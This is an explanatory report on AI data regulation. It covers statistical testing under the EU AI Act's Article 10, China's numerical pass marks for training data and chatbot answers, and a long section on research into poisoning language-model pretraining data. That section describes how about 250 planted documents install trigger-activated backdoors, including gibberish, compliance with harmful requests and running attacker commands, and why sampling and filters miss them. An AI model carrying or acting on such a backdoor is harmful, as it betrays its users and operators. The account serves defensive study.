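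The researchers had data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically considered patients for the extra care if they scored above a certain threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

The program had predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to treatment. A program that predicted spending accurately was therefore bound to underestimate their need. If the hospital had corrected the disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically considered, up from 17.7%.

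Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have fixed this, because the program would only have predicted their lower costs more precisely. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to make the program predict a combination of health and cost instead. On a national data set, the change reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

Article 10 could help prevent such an error, because the provider would have to state in writing that it used spending to represent need. A doctor who read that statement might object at once, but if the provider assesses itself, a doctor may never see it.

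Recruitment has a similar problem. A company may label past applicants as "good" if a manager hired them. The program then learns to predict whom managers used to hire, and reproduces any prejudice they had. Job performance would be a more relevant label, but the company has no performance records for the people it rejected.

### When proportional data are too few

A proportional test set can contain too few people from a small group, just as the proportional set of fruit photographs contained too few quinces. Suppose the maker of a CV-screening program tests it on 2,000 applications, and 60 of them come from members of an ethnic minority. That is 3%, the same as their share of real applicants. The program makes a mistake on six of the 60, an error rate of 10%.

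The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error m, with a measured error rate p and n people, is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.1 and n is 60, so m is 0.076, or about 8 percentage points. The true error rate for the group could be from about 2% to 18%. This approximation is rough with so few errors, and an exact method gives about 4% to 21%. For all 2,000 applicants together, the margin at the same error rate would be only 1.3 points, so anyone who looked only at the overall figure would think the test was precise.

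Turning the formula round shows how many people the tester needs for a given margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

For a margin of 2 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 860 people. The last column of the table shows how large the whole test set would have to be if the group still made up 3% of it.

| People from the small group | Margin of error | Total applications at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.6 points | 2,000 |
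| 200 | 4.2 points | 6,700 |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 13,300 |
| 864 | 2.0 points | 28,800 |

It is much cheaper to add about 800 applications from the group to the existing set, which brings the total to about 2,800. When calculating the overall error rate, the tester gives each person in the group less weight, so that the group again counts for 3%. The unweighted set no longer mirrors the applicants, but it is better evidence about each group. "Sufficiently representative" seems to allow this, since Article 10 also calls for statistical properties that suit the groups on whom the system will be used.

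Small numbers can also hide a real difference. If the program's error rate for everyone else is 5%, six errors in 60 for the minority is double that rate. But even if the program's true error rate for the minority were also 5%, it would make six or more errors in about one test in 13. That is too often for the tester to conclude, at the usual 5% significance threshold, that the program treats the group worse. The tester could truthfully report no significant difference, but that result would mostly reflect the small size of the test.

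The sample is even smaller when the metric is the share of qualified applicants whom the program wrongly rejects. If only 20 of the 60 are qualified, the margin at a 10% error rate rises to about 13 points. To reduce it to 2 points, the tester would need about 860 qualified people from the group, and perhaps 2,600 applicants to find them. Small employers cannot collect that many, although a provider that sells to hundreds of employers might. Article 10 does not set an acceptable margin.

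### The bias exception in Article 4a

To count an AI system's errors for an ethnic minority, the tester must know who belongs to it. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict between this law and the duty to look for discrimination. The original Act addressed the conflict with an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems.

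In July 2026 legislators deleted that paragraph and put the exception in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems can still use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Providers of other AI systems and models, and the organisations that use them, can now do so too. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits and may shut some groups out of a service. Article 4a allows these additional users to use the data but does not oblige them to look for bias.

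Moving the exception out of Article 10 also lets providers begin checking their data before that article applies in December 2027. If the exception had stayed there, it might have been unclear whether they could use it before then.

The Commission had proposed allowing the use of sensitive data where "necessary". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that legislators restored the 2024 Act's stricter test of "strictly necessary". A provider must therefore show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough, and record why. It must also limit access to the sensitive data and its reuse, and protect people's identities, for instance by replacing names with codes.

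Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which may make it difficult to hire an independent tester. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people concerned, but a retrained model needs a new test, and the provider may have deleted the necessary ethnic labels by then. It could ask new volunteers for their ethnicity each time, at some expense.

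### One standard finished, the rest in progress

In the EU, harmonised standards are meant to make phrases such as "sufficiently representative" workable by explaining how to check that they are met. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to find its own way to show that it complies.

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first of these standards to appear in the Official Journal was EN 18286:2026, in October 2026.

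EN 18286 covers quality management, including how a provider organises responsibilities, keeps records and handles complaints. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following it gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. The standard gives no such presumption for Article 10 or Article 15. A company with excellent approval procedures can still approve a test set that includes only 60 people from a minority.

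The standard for Article 10 will be prEN 18284, a draft on the quality and governance of data sets. It was still in development in October, as were other standards, such as those on risk management and accuracy. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards were not due until April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case the standards came too late.

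Companies that want to start now can use ISO/IEC 5259, a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. It defines measures for qualities such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, and describes how to manage data from collection to disposal. Following it does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. Users must set the acceptable values themselves. For example, a provider can use it to report that 60 people in its test set, or 3%, come from a minority, but would still have to decide whether that is enough.

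### Who writes the standards

The standards will settle questions that affect people's rights, such as how much evidence of equal treatment an employer's software needs. Yet the public cannot easily follow the committees of experts who write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of the responsible committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Their presence is useful because companies have much of the technical knowledge, but it is a problem when nobody outside can see whose arguments prevailed.

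In a reply published by the group, the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility for the content of the standards or how the bodies produce them. It can only review a finished standard and decide whether to endorse it. The Commission accepted that adding fundamental rights to a product-safety law might look like a new challenge for standard-setters.

After a civil society organisation complained, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the development of EU standards for AI. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explains that she wanted to know how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability. According to the European Commission's reply to her questions, she also considered that recent court decisions affected how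 far the Commission was responsible. In one of these decisions, in 2024, the EU's highest court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them.

On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An ombudsman can only make recommendations, but the request was well timed because the data standard was unfinished. Published minutes could show, for instance, whether anyone had proposed a minimum number of people per group, and why the committee had accepted or rejected it.

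### Arguments over the delay

The duties for Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, have moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for more in July 2025, when they called for a two-year pause. Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until the standards were available, arguing that companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks. Lawmakers largely accepted this argument in the preamble to the July 2026 law, and added that many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the Act.

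The Commission first proposed that the date the duties start should depend on when the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. This change was sensible because, under the Commission's plan, companies would have been less certain of the date, and those with experts on the standards committees might have gained from slow progress. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

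In November 2025 more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions described the Commission's package of changes to digital law, which included the delay to the AI Act, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their criticism concerned privacy rules. The delay gives companies another 16 months in which they can screen job applicants with software that nobody has had to test under the Act.

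The companies' argument is stronger for some duties than for others. Without a standard, two competent engineers could disagree about how to measure robustness, and a small firm might pay for tests that a supervisor later rejects. But a company can find out what its labels measure and count the people from each group in its test set without a European standard. Legislators could have applied those parts of Article 10 on time and postponed the rest.

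The delay can last longer for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must eventually comply. A CV-screening program first sold to a private employer in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without having to meet Article 10. Its maker would also have a reason not to redesign it, even if the program made more mistakes as the job market changed.

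## China's numerical limits for training data and model answers

China sets numerical limits for training data and model answers, while the EU's AI Act leaves such limits to each company. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company is supposed to reject any source of training data that is more than 5% unlawful or harmful. People then inspect at least 4,000 items of the data, and 96% must be acceptable. The model also answers at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of its answers must be acceptable. "Acceptable" mostly means free of forbidden content, not accurate or representative.

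### Who has to comply

The limits support the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a regulation that seven Chinese central government bodies issued in July 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only for its own staff is exempt. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register with local offices of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

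In February 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first detailed instructions for this assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment that the regulation requires.

A company can assess itself or hire an outside assessor, and it submits the assessment report when it applies to register. If it assesses itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report. The report gives a result for every clause. If the service fails a clause, the company must explain why, and the overall verdict is "partially meets the requirements". The document does not automatically bar a service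 that misses a pass mark from launching, but it does not specify whether that service can still register.

### The 2025 standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps nearly all the figures from 2024 but changes their status. The 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers are in the main text, while the pass marks for inspecting data and for refusals are now in an annex "for reference". The GB/T prefix means the whole standard is recommended, although its introduction links it to registration and official testing.

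Some checks became broader. In 2024, companies had to check only 4,000 items across all their training data, but the new annex requires 4,000 of each type, such as text or images. The test questions must now cover every language the service supports. Companies must also look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs.

The 2025 standard drops other clauses from the 2024 document. It no longer requires companies that build on somebody else's model to choose a registered one or to assess their chip supply. It also leaves out the 2024 instruction to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological and chemical weapons. British and American government testers look for similar dangers.

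### Sampling a source

A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open-source data set. The company samples the source before collecting data from it, then samples the collected data. If more than 5% of the content in either sample is unlawful or harmful, the company is not allowed to train on that source. An October 2023 draft would have required companies to blacklist such a source, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

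Neither version sets a sample size for this check. Suppose a company looks at 100 pages of a website and finds four bad ones. The true share of bad pages could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, so the company still wouldn't know whether the site is over the limit.

A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), adds a rule on variety. Each type of data must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of it. Taken literally, this allows no more than 100 sources for Chinese text, although a collection of web pages may draw on millions of sites. Companies probably count the whole collection as one source, in which case a very bad site can go unnoticed if the collection's average quality is good.

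### What 4,000 items can show

The company next filters all its data, using keywords, classification models (programs that sort content into categories) or human checks. Inspectors then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which no more than 4%, or 160, may contain a listed harm. If they find exactly 160, the 95% margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/4,000) ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. The size of the whole data set does not appear in the formula. As long as the company picks the items at random, 4,000 of them reveal as much about a billion documents as about a million.

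Factories use the same method, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a delivery of screws without measuring every screw. The table shows how often data of different quality would pass a single inspection of 4,000 items.

| True share of harmful items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The inspection reliably distinguishes data with 3% harmful items from data with 5%, but closer to the limit the result depends on chance. Neither version stops a company from drawing a new sample after a failure. If 4.5% of its items were harmful, a company that drew ten samples would have an even chance of passing at least once.

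A dataset that passes can also contain a great deal of harmful material, since 4% of a billion documents is 40 million. A sample of this size will almost certainly miss a few hundred documents that an attacker has planted.

Software performs a second check on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. This sample is far larger, but it may be weaker evidence. If the company uses the same keywords and classification models for this check as it used to filter the data, the software will find almost nothing, because the filtering has already removed everything it can detect.

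The 2025 annex is much stricter about personal information. Inspectors check 4,000 items, and the company must have the person's consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in them. A single violation fails the check. By the rule of three, a pass implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.075% of items are in violation. If one item in 1,000 broke the rule, the data would pass less than 2% of the time. Oddly, infringing personal information rights is also one of the harms that the general inspection tolerates in up to 4% of items.

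### Rules for the people who label data

Annotators add labels to data or write sample answers that teach a model how to respond. They must take a course and pass an exam before they start, and they may not review their own work. The 2024 document also required companies to give annotators adequate time for each task, but the 2025 standard dropped this clause.

A separate annotation standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), adds an arbitrator to settle disagreements and a supervisor to make spot checks. A reviewer must approve every example that teaches the model to avoid harmful answers, and if more than 5% of these fail, the company must discard the batch. Examples that teach ordinary tasks need only a spot check of each batch. Annotators redo the inaccurate ones, but if the check turns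 up any unlawful or harmful content, the company must discard the whole batch.

That rule gives companies a reason to check fewer examples, because the standard does not set a size for the spot check. Suppose one example in 1,000 is harmful. A company that checks 100 examples from a large batch has about a 10% chance of finding one and losing the batch. If it checks 1,000, the chance is 63%.

Accuracy counts for more in the testing of model answers than in the inspection of training data. Statements about geography, history and science must be correct, and answers must be useful. In the standard's example of a bad answer, someone who is going to Beijing asks about the city and is advised to visit Nanjing instead.

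### Questions for the model

The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions about the listed harms and updates them at least monthly. It also prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The table gives the minimum sample sizes and the margin of error for a model that scores exactly the pass mark.

| Test | Questions sampled | Pass mark | 95% margin |
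|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of listed harms | 1,000 | At least 90% | 1.9 points |
| Refusals when the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 2.5 points |
| Refusals when it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 2.5 points |

The 90% mark is an average over very different subjects. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about invasions of privacy, and a model that answered those 20 badly and the rest perfectly would score about 99%. The mark does not mean that one answer in ten would be harmful in ordinary use, because most users don't ask about subversion or trade secrets.

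The two refusal tests check for opposite errors, like sensitivity and specificity in medicine. A chatbot that refused every question would get full marks on the first test and fail the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid these subjects altogether. The chatbot has to discuss them without producing any of the political content on the list of harms.

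### What counts as harmful

Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from promoting terrorism or pornography to inciting subversion and harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, apply mainly to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. The 5% limit on sources doesn't cover these two.

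CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the training-data standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024). In its introduction, CSET notes that safety in the draft includes both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

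Data can therefore pass with a perfect score and still be poor by the standards of the British principle. A million pages of outdated medical advice might contain none of the listed harms. The inspection also doesn't check whose writing the data include, so text written entirely by young people in Shanghai could pass even if the chatbot is meant for farmers in Gansu. The content rules may even make data less representative, because a company that removes everything that harms the national image trains its model on an incomplete record of events and people's opinions of them.

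The rules on discrimination have a similar limit. Inspectors look for text that insults or disadvantages a group, but they don't measure whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, which is a problem with the British police's face search program.

Chinese law on training data covers more than forbidden content. The 2023 regulation requires companies to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The training-data standard requires them to assess whether the data are authentic, and to check for false information when they train on AI-generated text. But it sets no pass mark for either check, perhaps because a forbidden topic is easier to recognise than a false statement.

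### Are fixed numbers better?

An advantage of fixed numbers is that every company faces the same test and knows in advance what result it needs. A small company does not have to pay a lawyer to interpret "sufficiently representative". An official can also repeat the inspection with a fresh sample of 4,000 items and compare the results, which is harder when each company has chosen its own metric.

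The result still depends on the inspectors' judgement. Two people may disagree over whether an article about a bank failure harms the national image. If inspectors overlook a third of the harmful items, data that is 5.5% harmful will appear to be about 3.7% harmful and will usually pass. That error is three times the sampling margin, and reading more items would not reduce it.

Neither version explains why the limits are 5%, 96% and 90%. The limits also take little account of how much damage a failure could do. A text promoting terrorism and a breach of business ethics each count as one bad item. A chatbot that writes poems has to meet the same 90% mark as one that gives medical information. The medical service also needs protection "appropriate to the level of risk", but the standard words that requirement in general terms, as the EU does.

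A company can also prepare its model for the test, since it writes the questions itself. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The standard gives the bank used in the final assessment a different name, but doesn't require the company to keep the two banks separate. If the same questions serve both purposes, they are validation data, not test data. Monthly updates to the questions help a little, but it would be better for the regulator to test each model with questions the company has never seen.

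### What the registrations show

The number of registered services is growing fast. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had registered by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Another 435 applications had completed a simpler local registration because they run directly on an already registered model. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports another 72 for March and April, bringing the total number of registered services to 868.

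These figures cover only successful applicants, so they don't show how many failed, what the successful ones scored, or whether officials repeated any of the tests. If nearly every applicant passes, a list of registered services can't show whether the companies cleaned their data well or the assessments are lenient.

CSET, which also translated the 2025 standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its own assessment after every important update, but it does not define "important". A company that wants to release an update quickly can therefore decide that it does not qualify.

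## Poisoned training data: how few documents are enough

A few hundred planted documents can be enough to corrupt a model, and China's inspection of 4,000 items would almost certainly miss them. In October 2025, researchers reported that about 250 such documents gave language models of four different sizes a hidden behaviour, although they made up less than two millionths of the largest model's training text.

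Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to create a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears. Large language models are exposed to both attacks because their first stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of public web text, and anyone can publish on the web.

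### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker needs to plant more documents as models and their training data grow. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount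 of text. They repeated each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

The hidden behaviour was harmless, because the model just produced gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that researchers can measure gibberish easily and straight after pretraining. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, which is low for fluent text and high for random text. The text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

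With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models still wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. The 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, even though they made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the others.

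Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, an existing model of about 7 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The researchers varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so that after a trigger the model would comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again the number of planted examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

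### Share and count

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed share, hardly anyone could plant enough text to poison a large model. The table shows how many documents 0.1% would take, at the study's average of 1,680 tokens per planted document, and what share 250 documents would be.

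| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

In the experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, although the old assumption implied that the largest would need about 22 times as many as the smallest. More training data may help the attacker, since a developer who collects text from more places gives outsiders more chances to insert poisoned documents.

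Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger training set. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when model size stayed the same and only the amount of text changed. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't contradict what the poisoned documents teach.

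### Why a sample misses it

Suppose a training collection has 100 million documents and 250 of them are planted. A randomly chosen document is then a planted one with probability 0.0000025. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^4,000 ≈ 0.01

or 1%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, inspectors would need 3/0.0000025 documents by the rule of three, which is 1.2 million. At one a minute, that is 20,000 hours of reading, or more than ten years of work for one person. The reader would also have to recognise the document as planted, and the other 249 would still be in the collection.

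Acceptance sampling works for screws because a few bad ones in a large delivery do little harm, but a few planted documents can be enough to poison a model. Even if a random sample of 4,000 documents from a collection of 100 million were all clean, by the rule of three the collection could still contain 75,000 planted ones, 300 times the 250 that the study needed.

The collection in this example is 99.99975% clean. It can be relevant, representative and nearly free of errors, as the British principle and Article 10 of the EU's AI Act require, and still produce an unsafe model. Those qualities describe the data as a whole, but poisoning depends on a tiny part that somebody chose. The Act sensibly treats poisoning as a security matter in Article 15.

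### What the study left open

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour, such as secretly sending out private data. The largest model in the 250-document study was also much smaller than frontier models, and the team did not test whether the gibberish survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the hidden behaviour slowly weakened.

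Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, so knowing how many documents are needed helps attackers less than it seems.

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous hidden behaviour, running a command chosen by the attacker, would survive later training. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The hidden behaviour survived the clean training.

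When 0.1% of the pretraining text was planted, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. The smallest agent did so on 13.1% and 2.1% of prompts, respectively. With 2,500 planted documents and the less effective trigger, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. Training a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more planted text than training it to produce gibberish. All three models read the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of planted documents needed would stay constant as the training data grow.

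Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a different effect of model size. Their planted text favoured one company over a competitor and shifted the models' preferences without any trigger. Later training on clean instructions weakened the bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because a bias towards a company can show up in ordinary answers, where further training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the training data happen to contain its trigger.

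The share of planted text still matters for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of the training text is corrupted. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, halving the corrupted share would halve the damage. If it were 2, as the researchers prove for a broad class of smooth models, halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted value was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Their result doesn't contradict the 250-document study, because a model that writes gibberish only after a trigger does almost as well as before on clean text. But an attacker who wants to cause general damage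 does have to plant more text as the training data grow.

### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025), published before any of these results, sets out what organisations should do about poisoning and other attacks. It applies to developers, to organisations that operate AI systems, and to "data custodians", who control access to data and keep them intact. The table lists its main provisions on poisoning, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

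| Measure | Status in the Code |
|---|---|
| Protect training and test data against unauthorised access | Shall |
| Check and clean data | Shall |
| Document how and where public training data were obtained | Shall |
| Record the address of each web page and when it was collected | Should |
| Test models for security before release | Shall |
| Use independent security testers | Should |
| Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoning | Should |

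The whole Code is voluntary, so even a "shall" applies only to organisations that choose to follow it.

The government submitted the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for an international standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats these provisions almost word for word. ETSI adopted it as European Standard EN 304 223 in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline placed no obligation on companies. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The standard could still spread through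 contracts, because it recommends that organisations check whether their outside suppliers follow it.

### Records and access

The Code's reason for keeping records is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only "after training (if at all)". If someone reports that a web page was poisoned in March, a developer with a record of its data's origin can look up whether and when it collected that page. But the Code only recommends recording the address and date, so a developer that wrote "public web pages, collected in 2025" could arguably meet the requirement and still be unable to carry out this check.

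Records also don't prevent an attack, and repairing the damage may mean retraining the model from scratch. Guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American, Australian and New Zealand counterparts recommends using authoritative sources where possible and keeping a cryptographically signed database of where data came from, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025). A signature can show whether anyone has altered a file since it was signed, but not whether a page was already poisoned when the developer collected it.

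Access controls protect the data that a company keeps private. The Code requires separate development environments where people and programs have only the permissions they need. These controls matter most for fine-tuning, because companies often get the examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues warn that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. But access controls cannot keep poison out of pretraining data from the public web. The case for both records and access controls rests mainly on reasoning, whereas researchers have tested filters directly.

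### Filters and duplicates

Filters have produced mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three programs that look for unusual text, on a collection in which about 2% of the examples were planted. The programs flagged the most suspicious 2%, and in most configurations they caught no planted examples. The planted share was about 8,000 times larger than in the example of 250 documents among 100 million.

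*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a more successful filter for images with captions. It looks for patterns that many examples share, since a poisoner usually has to repeat a pattern for the model to learn it. The filter suppressed a variety of attacks in tests of 19 configurations. However, attackers who adapt to it remain a problem, and it discards some examples even when the data is clean.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in a hospital. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of 100 million documents still leaves 99 million to train on, and nobody has to investigate each discarded document. Missing poisoned documents is much more serious. If up to 100 planted documents do no harm, as in the gibberish experiments, the filter has to remove at least 60% of them when an attacker plants 250, and at least 96% when an attacker plants 2,500.

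Developers already clean web text to improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues simulated how this affects text that outsiders plant on other people's web pages. About 5.5% of the pages with planted text passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with ordinary text from outsiders. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, mainly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Over the whole process, the researchers estimated that planted text could reach the training data through 0.13% of the web pages collected, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection.

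Removing duplicate documents made no difference in this simulation. It catches copies of a whole page, but the same planted text can appear on many different pages. Having a model rewrite the pages in new words removed the gibberish attacks, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived.

### Testing the trained model

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Repeating ordinary trials does not help, because conversations without the trigger provide no evidence of how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

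Other tests examine the model's internal workings. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use a small set of clean data to detect a poisoned model, spot inputs that contain a trigger, or train the bad behaviour away. These methods need the model's weights, which companies that rent a model from a cloud provider usually don't have.

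Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to run a command before it can cause damage. Its operator can limit its permissions, keep it in an isolated environment, or require a person to approve risky commands. Analysing logs, as the Code recommends, is a weaker measure because it may reveal an attack only after the command has run. Neither approach would help much against a chatbot that has learned to recommend one company's products over another's, since each answer could look like ordinary advice.

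## Public confidence and the commercial development of AI

The British government's reason for wanting AI systems tested and proven was economic. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport argued in 2022 that research and commercialisation could "continue apace" only if people had confidence in "the proper functioning of systems". The argument is plausible, but it holds only if proof that a system works makes people more confident, greater confidence leads them to use AI more, the extra use brings in revenue or investment, and some of that money pays for research.

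The department offered little evidence for any of this. It warned that unclear rules could damage consumer trust and growth, and cited a survey in which 70% of businesses wanted more help with the law on data. It also cited the government's tracker survey of public attitudes, in which 31% of people worried that the benefits of data and AI would not reach everyone equally. Its other example was Meta, which blamed unclear rules when it shut down face recognition on Facebook. None of this evidence shows that people avoid AI because they doubt it works.

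The policy paper also mixed public confidence with business confidence. In its example, a start-up hesitates to sell legal and medical advice because it doesn't know what compliance will cost. Clearer rules would help that company even if the public's opinion of AI stayed the same.

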